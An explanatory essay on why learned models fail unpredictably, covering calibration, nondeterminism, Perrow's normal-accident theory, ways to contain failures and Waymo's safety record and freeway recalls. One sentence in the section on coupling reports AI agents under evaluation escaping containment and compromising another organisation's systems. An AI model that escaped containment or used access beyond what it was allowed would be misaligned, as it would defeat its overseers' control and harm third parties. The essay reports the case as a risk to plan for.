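# Why machine-learning systems fail unpredictably, and what that means for governing them

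## How a learned model works and why its errors are not bugs

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems, programs that read X-rays and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude all use learned models. Machine learning suits tasks for which nobody can write adequate rules, such as deciding whether a patch of grey pixels is a tumour. But a learned model can get a case wrong even when every line of its code does what the programmer intended. Engineers and regulators disagree about how to respond to such errors. Some would assume they will happen and plan for them, some would engineer them away, and others would demand proof that they are rare before anyone uses the system. How sensible each response seems depends largely on the nature of these errors.

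### Fitting a model to examples

A bank that wants to flag fraudulent card payments starts with examples, say several million past payments, each with its details (amount, country, hour, shop) and a label for whether it was fraud. Engineers choose a formula that turns a payment's details into a probability of fraud between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple fraud model may have a few dozen, while a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions. Before training, a large model's parameters are mostly random, so its output is useless.

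Training means changing the parameters to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a payment was fraud and the model gave fraud a probability of 0.9, the loss on that payment is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the loss is highest for confident mistakes. The training software averages the loss over a handful of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that average, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Then the engineers freeze the parameters and apply the formula to new payments. The finished model may behave roughly as if it contained a rule such as "flag foreign purchases after midnight",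 but nobody wrote that rule and it doesn't appear in any line of the program.

Using the model on new payments means assuming that they resemble the old ones, with the same kinds of cases in about the same proportions. If they do, the model's average error on new cases is its generalisation error. Engineers estimate it by holding back some of the examples during training and testing the model on those. It is usually higher than the error on the training examples, because a flexible enough formula can memorise them. When thieves change their habits, for example, new payments no longer resemble the old ones, so the test result is a poor guide and the model's error rate can change over time, which engineers call drift.

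Part of the error would remain even in the best possible model. Suppose that 3% of the payments with identical recorded details are fraud. A model must give all of these payments the same answer, and the best yes-or-no answer is "honest", which is wrong 3% of the time. Statisticians call this part of the error irreducible noise. Another million examples would not reduce it, but recording more details about each payment might.

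A model that outputs probabilities can also be judged on calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow an illustration from the statistician A. P. Dawid: for a calibrated weather forecaster, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same standard to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. An agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still know nothing about any particular case. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated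 but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should normally produce at least a minimal form of it. If a model gave its favoured outputs too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training would not normally stop there. Later stages of training have other objectives and can undo this. Calibration charts for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, show stated probabilities close to the real frequencies before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and further off afterwards. The damage does not look permanent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found noticeably better calibration in the recent ones.

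### How a language model picks its words

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the label is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Tokens average about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *Glossary* defines pretraining as the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word from the text before it. Developers then train the model further on chosen texts and human rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions.

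The finished model takes in a text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers from the same model, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

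Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each score by the temperature *T* before converting it to a probability, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). With three candidate tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a 67% chance at *T* = 1, 87% at *T* = 0.5 and 51% at *T* = 2. Because division by zero is undefined, "temperature zero" by convention means always taking the highest-scoring token. Some newer models don't let developers change the temperature. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 accept only a temperature of 1.0, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting.

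A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where no random draw remains. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts diverged from there because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

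This happens because computers store such numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its software picks an order of additions that is fast for the current batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at 9 a.m. and at noon, and when two tokens nearly tie, that difference can change which one is chosen.

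Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two scores must be for batching to change the model's choice. They ran a small language model on 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The choice changed 62 times, always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of the choices. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, which rules out random hardware variation as the cause. The rate was about one change in 500 tokens, so a long answer has many opportunities to change. In another test, on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere between the two conditions. Further training to widen the gap between the top scores reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

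A more thorough remedy is to rewrite the routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. When Horace He's team did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Engineers can therefore remove this variation between runs if they accept slower runs, but wrong answers become repeatable along with the right ones.

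### Bugs and learned errors

A typical software bug is in a specific part of the code. Suppose a payroll program starts overtime after 41 hours because someone typed 41 instead of the contract's 40. Everyone who works 41 hours in a week loses an hour's overtime. A programmer can reproduce the fault, trace it to the line, correct it and check that the fault has gone, usually without changing anything else.

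Suppose the bank's fraud model blocks a nurse who buys petrol at 3 a.m. after a shift. The program did its arithmetic correctly. The wrong answer came from all the parameters together, and the same parameters catch real thieves at 3 a.m. Retraining the model with more night-shift workers among the examples may well help the nurse, but it changes many parameters at once and so alters the answers on other payments, some of them for the worse. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore counts retraining as a form of repair and warns that test evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid afterwards.

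The bank could not have found the error by reading the code either. Somebody has to try cases, and it is hard to know which. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, with an appendix on how AI differs from traditional software. The appendix lists the difficulty of determining what to test, the difficulty of predicting how large pretrained models will fail, and an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". It also notes that many systems contain billions or even trillions of decision points.

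Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a learned error. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. A language model receives a word in chunks, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, and must have learned the spelling of each chunk indirectly. This is a reasonable explanation, but it came after the error and doesn't identify a line of code that anyone could correct. The remedy that worked was a different model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps. It spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Fabrications, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact, are also learned errors.

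Learned systems also have ordinary bugs, because a lot of conventional software surrounds the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three. In August and September 2025, a routing mistake sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts; at the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A faulty configuration put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic corrected the routing and withdrew the changes that caused the other two bugs, without retraining any model.

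The compiler flaw somewhat blurs the contrast between bugs and model errors. Its symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change there as a precaution. Reproducibility is therefore a weak test of whether something is a bug. A better test is whether it has a definite cause that engineers can undo without changing the model. Users can seldom tell this from one bad answer.

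### What "unpredictable" means

People often explain AI systems' mistakes by calling the systems probabilistic. They may mean that the output varies from run to run, or that the behaviour came from statistical fitting, so nobody wrote it down and nobody can read it off. A system can have either property without the other. The fraud model does no random sampling, so with fixed parameters and arithmetic it will block the nurse's payment every time. Still, nobody could have foreseen this without trying that payment or one very like it, and setting the temperature to zero does not make such errors easier to foresee. A second model, trained on the same data and just as accurate in tests, might let the nurse's payment through and block somebody else's, which researchers call underspecification.

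Random error varies from run to run on the same input, while systematic error recurs in the same direction. A single wrong answer can contain both. DeepSeek-V3's count of Ds varied between 2 and 3 (random error) but was always too high (systematic error).

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency separately from its accuracy. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and scored the consistency of a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 in every run, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. The two look equal in an ordinary accuracy table, but only with the first can a user learn which tasks not to give it. Consistency was low in all 15 models, and the smaller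 models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones.

How predictable errors are also depends on whether one is predicting their total or which decisions will be wrong. Suppose the bank's model makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 1%, or about 10,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the total will lie between 9,800 and 10,200 on about 19 days out of 20. The bank can use that range to decide how many complaints staff to hire, but it does not know in advance which customers the errors will affect. The model's probabilities need not help, even if they are perfectly calibrated, because a model that reports 99% confidence in every decision would be perfectly calibrated at this error rate without distinguishing the wrong decisions from the right ones.

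The daily total is steady only if the errors are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the payments come in 1,000 groups of 1,000 near-identical cases, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The average is still 10,000 errors a day, but the standard deviation rises to about 3,100, and days with 5,000 or 15,000 errors become ordinary. The errors also arrive together, so every customer of one shop may have their card refused on the same afternoon. The 1% error rate itself was measured on past payments and holds only while new payments resemble them.

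An error rate also doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% can still have a good average. In their simulated customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Most of the bank's 10,000 errors will be declined payments for things like coffee, or small frauds that go undetected. One may be a declined payment for a house deposit due that day, which the error rate counts the same as the coffee.

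## The case for assuming that failure will happen

Some people assume that a learned model will fail at some point, and they put much of their effort into limiting the damage. A bank that can't predict which payments its model will wrongly block could, for example, set up a phone line in advance, with staff who can release a blocked house deposit within minutes. Many people who take this approach draw on the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who built a general theory of accidents after studying a near-catastrophe at a nuclear power station.

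### Perrow and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and more than half of the reactor's core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures behind the accident. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and made things worse. About two hours into the accident, someone arrived who saw what was wrong. Otherwise, the rest of the core might have melted too.

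Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, bases its explanation on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In one of Perrow's examples, a tanker scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and oil seeped through the gash into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast and nobody can pause them or isolate a failed part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later it will have what Perrow calls a normal accident, in which small failures combine to defeat the safeguards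 and spread before anyone understands them.

Perrow says that the "normal" in "normal accident" is "not a statement of frequency." He compares such accidents to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. He distinguishes them from the far more common accidents in which a component fails and people could have prevented it. He puts the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor and the Bhopal chemical leak in the preventable group because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes.

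Perrow thought that trying harder would not be enough to prevent catastrophes in complex, tightly coupled systems. He wanted society to abandon the most dangerous ones, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### From reactors to learned models

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators often cannot see why a model produced an output, and networked systems can act faster than a person can intervene. He makes an exception for uses such as criminal sentencing, where a model's output takes effect only through slow human institutions. He worries most about military and other competitive uses, which reward speed. He advises regulators to look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, to limit a system's autonomy or speed outside its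 intended setting, and to encourage companies to share incident reports. He also wants a variety of AI designs in use, so that one flaw does not affect every system at once. Maas describes these proposals as largely speculative.

In *AI Accidents*, written for American policymakers, Arnold and Toner (2021) expect more accidents where competitors are rushing, where systems are complex or very fast, where users are untrained or distracted, and where many copies of one model are in use. In one of their invented scenarios, a driverless-taxi company teaches its cars to brake for human faces and sends the update to the whole fleet. The cars then brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements, causing thousands of collisions. Arnold and Toner recommend sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, developing standards and a national test platform, and cooperating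 with other countries. Most of these measures would make failures rarer or easier to understand, but would do little to contain a failure that had already started.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to Perrow's chart of technologies. They judged the AI of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to increase, and it has. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested act through other software, one step after another. Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's. AI is widely available, so failures can start almost anywhere, and it is incomplete, because developers release models that work only up to a certain accuracy. They also point out that a faster system makes more errors in the same time than a slower one with the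 same error rate. To loosen the coupling between a language model and a car's controls, they suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation.

These applications of Perrow's theory are rather loose. Bianchi and colleagues present Chernobyl as confirming it, and Maas lists Challenger among the accidents it has helped people understand, but Perrow counts neither as a normal accident. The nurse's blocked payment isn't one either, because a single component gave a wrong answer and no failures interacted unexpectedly. Perrow thinks that people can prevent component failures, so the case for assuming that AI will fail needs a further reason, which is that nobody can fully prevent the errors of a learned component.

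### The argument in steps

Nobody can list a learned model's errors in advance. Engineers could validate many older automated systems by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. Modern models have too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, as Arnold and Toner point out, and checking a sample of decisions shows how a model behaves on average but not in extreme cases. Some errors will therefore remain undiscovered when the model goes into use.

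Heavy use makes even a rare failure likely. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one failure per million uses, that chance is about 10% over 100,000 uses, 63% over a million and 95% over three million. The bank's model makes a million decisions a day, so it would reach three million in three days. For small *p*, the result depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of failures. A developer who wanted at most a 5% chance of any failure in a million uses would need a failure rate of about one in 20 million.

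The formula assumes that each use fails independently. If the million uses come in groups of 1,000 that all fail or all succeed together, like the bank's grouped payments earlier, the chance of any failure falls from 63% to 0.1%, but any failure is then 1,000 failures at once. The expected number of failures is one either way. A fleet of taxis that all run the same model is closer to the grouped case, so it could go a long time without a failure and then have many in one day.

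Coupling affects how far an error spreads before anyone notices it. Arnold and Toner imagine an electricity company whose software starts and stops power stations according to predicted prices. An engineer elsewhere accidentally puts simulated data showing a large oversupply of power into a public feed. Someone corrects the mistake within seconds, but by then the software has shut down several plants and caused a regional blackout. Many published examples are invented, including the electricity-grid and social-welfare scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, and compromised another organisation's live systems.

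An operator who relies only on prevention will probably face a failure one day without a plan for it, so oversight should also cover detection, containment and recovery. Suppose a model fails once per million uses, and safeguards stop 99 out of 100 failures from doing harm. Over three million uses, the safeguards reduce the chance of a harmful failure from 95% to about 3%, provided they don't tend to fail on the same occasions as the model. Making the model 100 times more reliable would achieve the same, but the developer may not know how to do that. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) advises people to expect models to fail and to examine how well the fail-safes work.

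Sometimes luck keeps a failure from becoming a catastrophe. *Accidents, Normal* reports that after Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None was, because other conditions, such as a dense population downwind, were missing.

### What to build

The simplest measure is to limit the model's authority. The bank could let its model hold a payment for an hour but not close an account. Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing its path. Investigators found that the system was not designed to identify such a lorry and could not identify it. Dobbe concludes that engineers should either enable the system to detect such predictable hazards or restrict it to situations where its errors can't create danger.

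It also helps if people can undo the model's actions. Dobbe recommends systems that let operators act in small steps and notice reversible errors before the consequences become unacceptable. The confirmation screen that Bianchi and colleagues suggest serves a similar purpose, though it adds some delay. It helps only if the user reads the question, and people tend to stop checking a system after seeing it work well for months.

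The operator needs a fallback that works without the model. For the bank, this might be a short list of fixed rules and a team that reviews suspicious payments by hand. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, advises operators to pause a failing system and switch to a temporary alternative if one exists. The bank may not have one if it dismissed its reviewers when it bought the model.

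Staged release means giving a new model to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from common errors but does little to reveal rare ones. If a model fails once per million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only a 1% chance of showing a failure. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring after full release and remain able to return to the old version.

Logs let investigators work out what happened. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares them to aircraft flight recorders. It calls for records that connect a system's behaviour to the decisions people made when building and running it, and warns that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. For a language model, a useful log would include the full input, the output, the settings and the exact model version, because sending the same question again may not reproduce the answer.

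Staff also have to practise responding to failure. Kroll and colleagues recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, so that members can raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. They also describe "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately cause faults in a live system and practise recovering from them. Such preparation seems to be uncommon. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main findings that organisations detect incidents too late and that their capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

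IAPP asks organisations whether their employees know who can decide to stop operations. That should be a named person who can be reached at any hour and doesn't need permission from a manager whose bonus depends on keeping the system running.

Safeguards can themselves cause accidents. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a new safety device, and *Normal Accidents* describes how adding backup components to a reactor makes it more complex. Maas expects the same of AI, since monitoring software and automatic fail-safes can fail silently or react unexpectedly. This is a good reason to remove something, such as a permission or a connection to another system, before adding a second system to watch the first.

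### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations run hazardous systems for decades with few accidents. The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues, who became known as high-reliability theorists, studied several, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attribute the low number of accidents to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. If they are right, good management can largely prevent accidents even in complex, tightly coupled systems, and Perrow was too pessimistic.

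The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since few organisations have had stronger reasons to be careful. According to Perrow's entry, Sagan judged high-reliability theory inadequate because training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. High-reliability theorists can still point out that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because long periods without accidents are to be expected if accidents are inevitable but rare.

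The disagreement between the two schools matters less for AI than it may seem, because high-reliability organisations also assume that failure will happen. Kroll and colleagues describe these organisations' "preoccupation with failure", which means treating small anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the system. The schools disagree about whether such habits are enough, but both give reasons to adopt them.

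AI companies may find these habits harder to copy. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing chart and a message from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had none. The United States then set up a national reporting system, which promised immunity in most cases and received more than 4,000 reports a year, according to *Normal Accidents*. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but Maas doubts that near misses will be as easy to recognise in some AI systems. A customer whose card the bank wrongly refuses will probably complain, but a chatbot user who believes a false answer won't know there is an error to report.

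Large internet companies keep complex, constantly changing services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service may have, and engineers can delay new features once it is used up. Kroll and colleagues credit the success of this approach less to the technology than to managers' willingness to commit in advance. However, downtime is much easier to measure than a machine-learning system's wrong answers.

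### A planning rule that can become an excuse

"Assume failure" is a rule for planning, like holding fire drills, and it applies whether a system fails every week or once in a century, so it can't be used to estimate how often failures will occur. Its defenders can reply that preparation makes sense for any heavily used system with a failure rate above zero, which is true of cheap precautions such as logs. But deciding how much to spend on a fallback, or whether to release the system at all, requires knowing how frequent and how severe the failures are. This is one reason why others demand proof that failures are rare before a system is used.

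A more serious worry is that companies will use the rule to excuse releasing poor systems, because if accidents are normal, nobody seems to be at fault. Kroll and colleagues object that people knew about the risks behind many famous disasters beforehand and did not act on them. Even Three Mile Island may be partly such a case. Barkett and colleagues describe how operators there handled minor anomalies for years with informal workarounds and no systematic reporting, until the workarounds became standard practice. They think this account complements Perrow's. Perrow agrees that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but thinks one would have happened eventually even if it had.

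The best protection against this abuse is to make the developer justify each stage of a release. Barkett and colleagues propose that a system should advance only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people who can halt it should be independent of those who can ship it. They argue that NASA had reversed this burden of proof before the Challenger launch, so engineers who were worried about the cold had to prove that launching was unsafe. They see similar pressures in AI companies today, though they admit that the public evidence is also consistent with companies learning and adapting.

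Perrow's own version is harder to use as an excuse, because he was willing to conclude that some systems should not exist. Bianchi and colleagues rule this out, writing that abandoning AI "is not an option". That may be true of AI as a whole, but a hospital choosing software for one task can still reject AI. Dobbe suggests that safety analysis could be most useful in helping people decide whether to use an AI system at all.

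## Two rival views: reduce the errors, or require proof first

Two other schools of thought focus on how often a system fails, which a plan for coping with failure does not address. Some engineers and companies want to measure the failure rate, reduce it, and use a system once it makes fewer errors than the people who do the job now. Specialists in safety-critical systems want developers to show that grave failures will be rare before anyone relies on the system.

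### Measure the errors and bring them down

Reliability engineers have long studied how often machines break. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes applying their methods to AI. The basic quantity is the reliability function *R*(*t*), the probability that a system runs for a time *t* without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, then *R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), and the average time to failure is 1/λ. Suppose a customer-service chatbot grants a wrong refund once in 2,000 conversations on average. Its chance of completing 1,000 conversations without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A regulator could set a target in these terms, and the post suggests requiring companies to report incidents so that there is data to check whether systems meet it.

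The constant failure rate is a large assumption. The post describes a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common at first, then settle down, then rise again as parts wear out. A model has no parts to wear out, but drift can raise its failure rate in much the same way. The post also classes a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian, as "random" because the car had no training for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. That label seems wrong, because another car with the same software would probably have made the same mistake. This makes the error systematic, and an average time between failures does not reveal systematic errors.

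People who hold this view want to compare a system with whoever it replaces. The bank's human reviewers block honest customers too. If they wrongly block 2% of payments and the model wrongly blocks 1%, keeping the reviewers until the model is perfect means blocking more people like the nurse. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, makes the same argument about cars. It cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

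Suppose drivers in some region injure 1,000 people a year. Driverless cars that would injure 900 instead are ready now, and ten more years of work would reduce that to 200. Releasing the first cars now would spare 100 people a year, or 1,000 over the decade, as long as the better cars still arrive on time. They might not if an early disaster turned the public against the technology or if the company lost its reason to improve.

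Falling error rates also make some rules go out of date. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every payment because today's model is wrong 1% of the time. That law could still be in force when a later model is wrong 0.01% of the time and the reviewers make most of the mistakes. Supporters therefore prefer limits on outcomes, such as injuries per million miles, to rules about how a system must work. Such limits require somebody to count the outcomes for both people and machines.

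### Waymo's record on city streets

Driving is the best case for this approach because police have recorded crashes for decades and governments estimate how far people drive. Few other jobs have such records. Nobody has a comparable count, for example, of the false statements lawyers or doctors make per million sentences.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82% (about 183 crashes instead of 1,024). For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95% (about 3 instead of 58). This second figure is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to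 99%.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. They include crashes that were someone else's fault. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also multiplies the human injury rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

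The results vary by city:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies less between cities than the human rate does. Its cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their improvement over human drivers is bigger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. A target of "80% better than people" would therefore be much easier to meet in some places than in others. The improvement also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear crashes,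 compared with 169 expected.

Waymo's comparison is with all human driving, including by people who were drunk or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car would want a comparison with drivers like that. Waymo says no public data exist for taxi drivers, but it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars of model years 2018 to 2021. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

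TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Both rates are higher than in Waymo's own injury figures, so the two studies probably count different kinds of crash. In both studies, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, and I see no plausible correction that would reverse this for city streets.

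### Closed freeway lanes

On freeways, however, Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered construction zones. On 11 April 2026, one drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. According to the report Waymo filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

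The problem came back, with 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November (date from Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another car tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

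On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department noted that the Highway 101 incident had happened despite earlier corrective actions. Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and no car hit anything.

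Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, and Rivers thinks each covers its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy on 30 November, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished installing the fix for this problem on 6 November.

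Waymo's injury statistics could not have revealed the freeway problem, because they count injuries and use a human benchmark that excludes freeways. All 13 of the spring incidents happened on three days. Errors tend to cluster like this in a fleet with shared software.

Because its cars share software, Waymo was also able to update every affected car within two weeks in June, which nobody could do with human drivers. The update did not solve the problem, though. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall's fix failed too, since most known violations came after it.

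People who favour measurement can reply that the system worked, because somebody counted the incidents and the regulator stopped the cars before anyone was hurt. But construction workers were exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

### Require good reasons first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want the evidence to come earlier. They call a system "assured" if there are good reasons to believe that it will not cause certain harms, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands (occasions when the system has to do its job). Assurance is the process of justifying that belief, so a clean record is not enough by itself. They would normally require assurance only where the harm is so serious that it must be rare, so a chatbot that suggests recipes would not need it.

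Whether a system meets the one-in-a-million figure depends on what counts as a demand. If each mile is a demand, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles meets it, and the human rate of 3.77 does not. These rates are averages over all miles, most of which are easy. If each closed freeway lane is a demand, 11 failures in under six weeks would meet the figure only if the cars had come across at least 11 million closed lanes.

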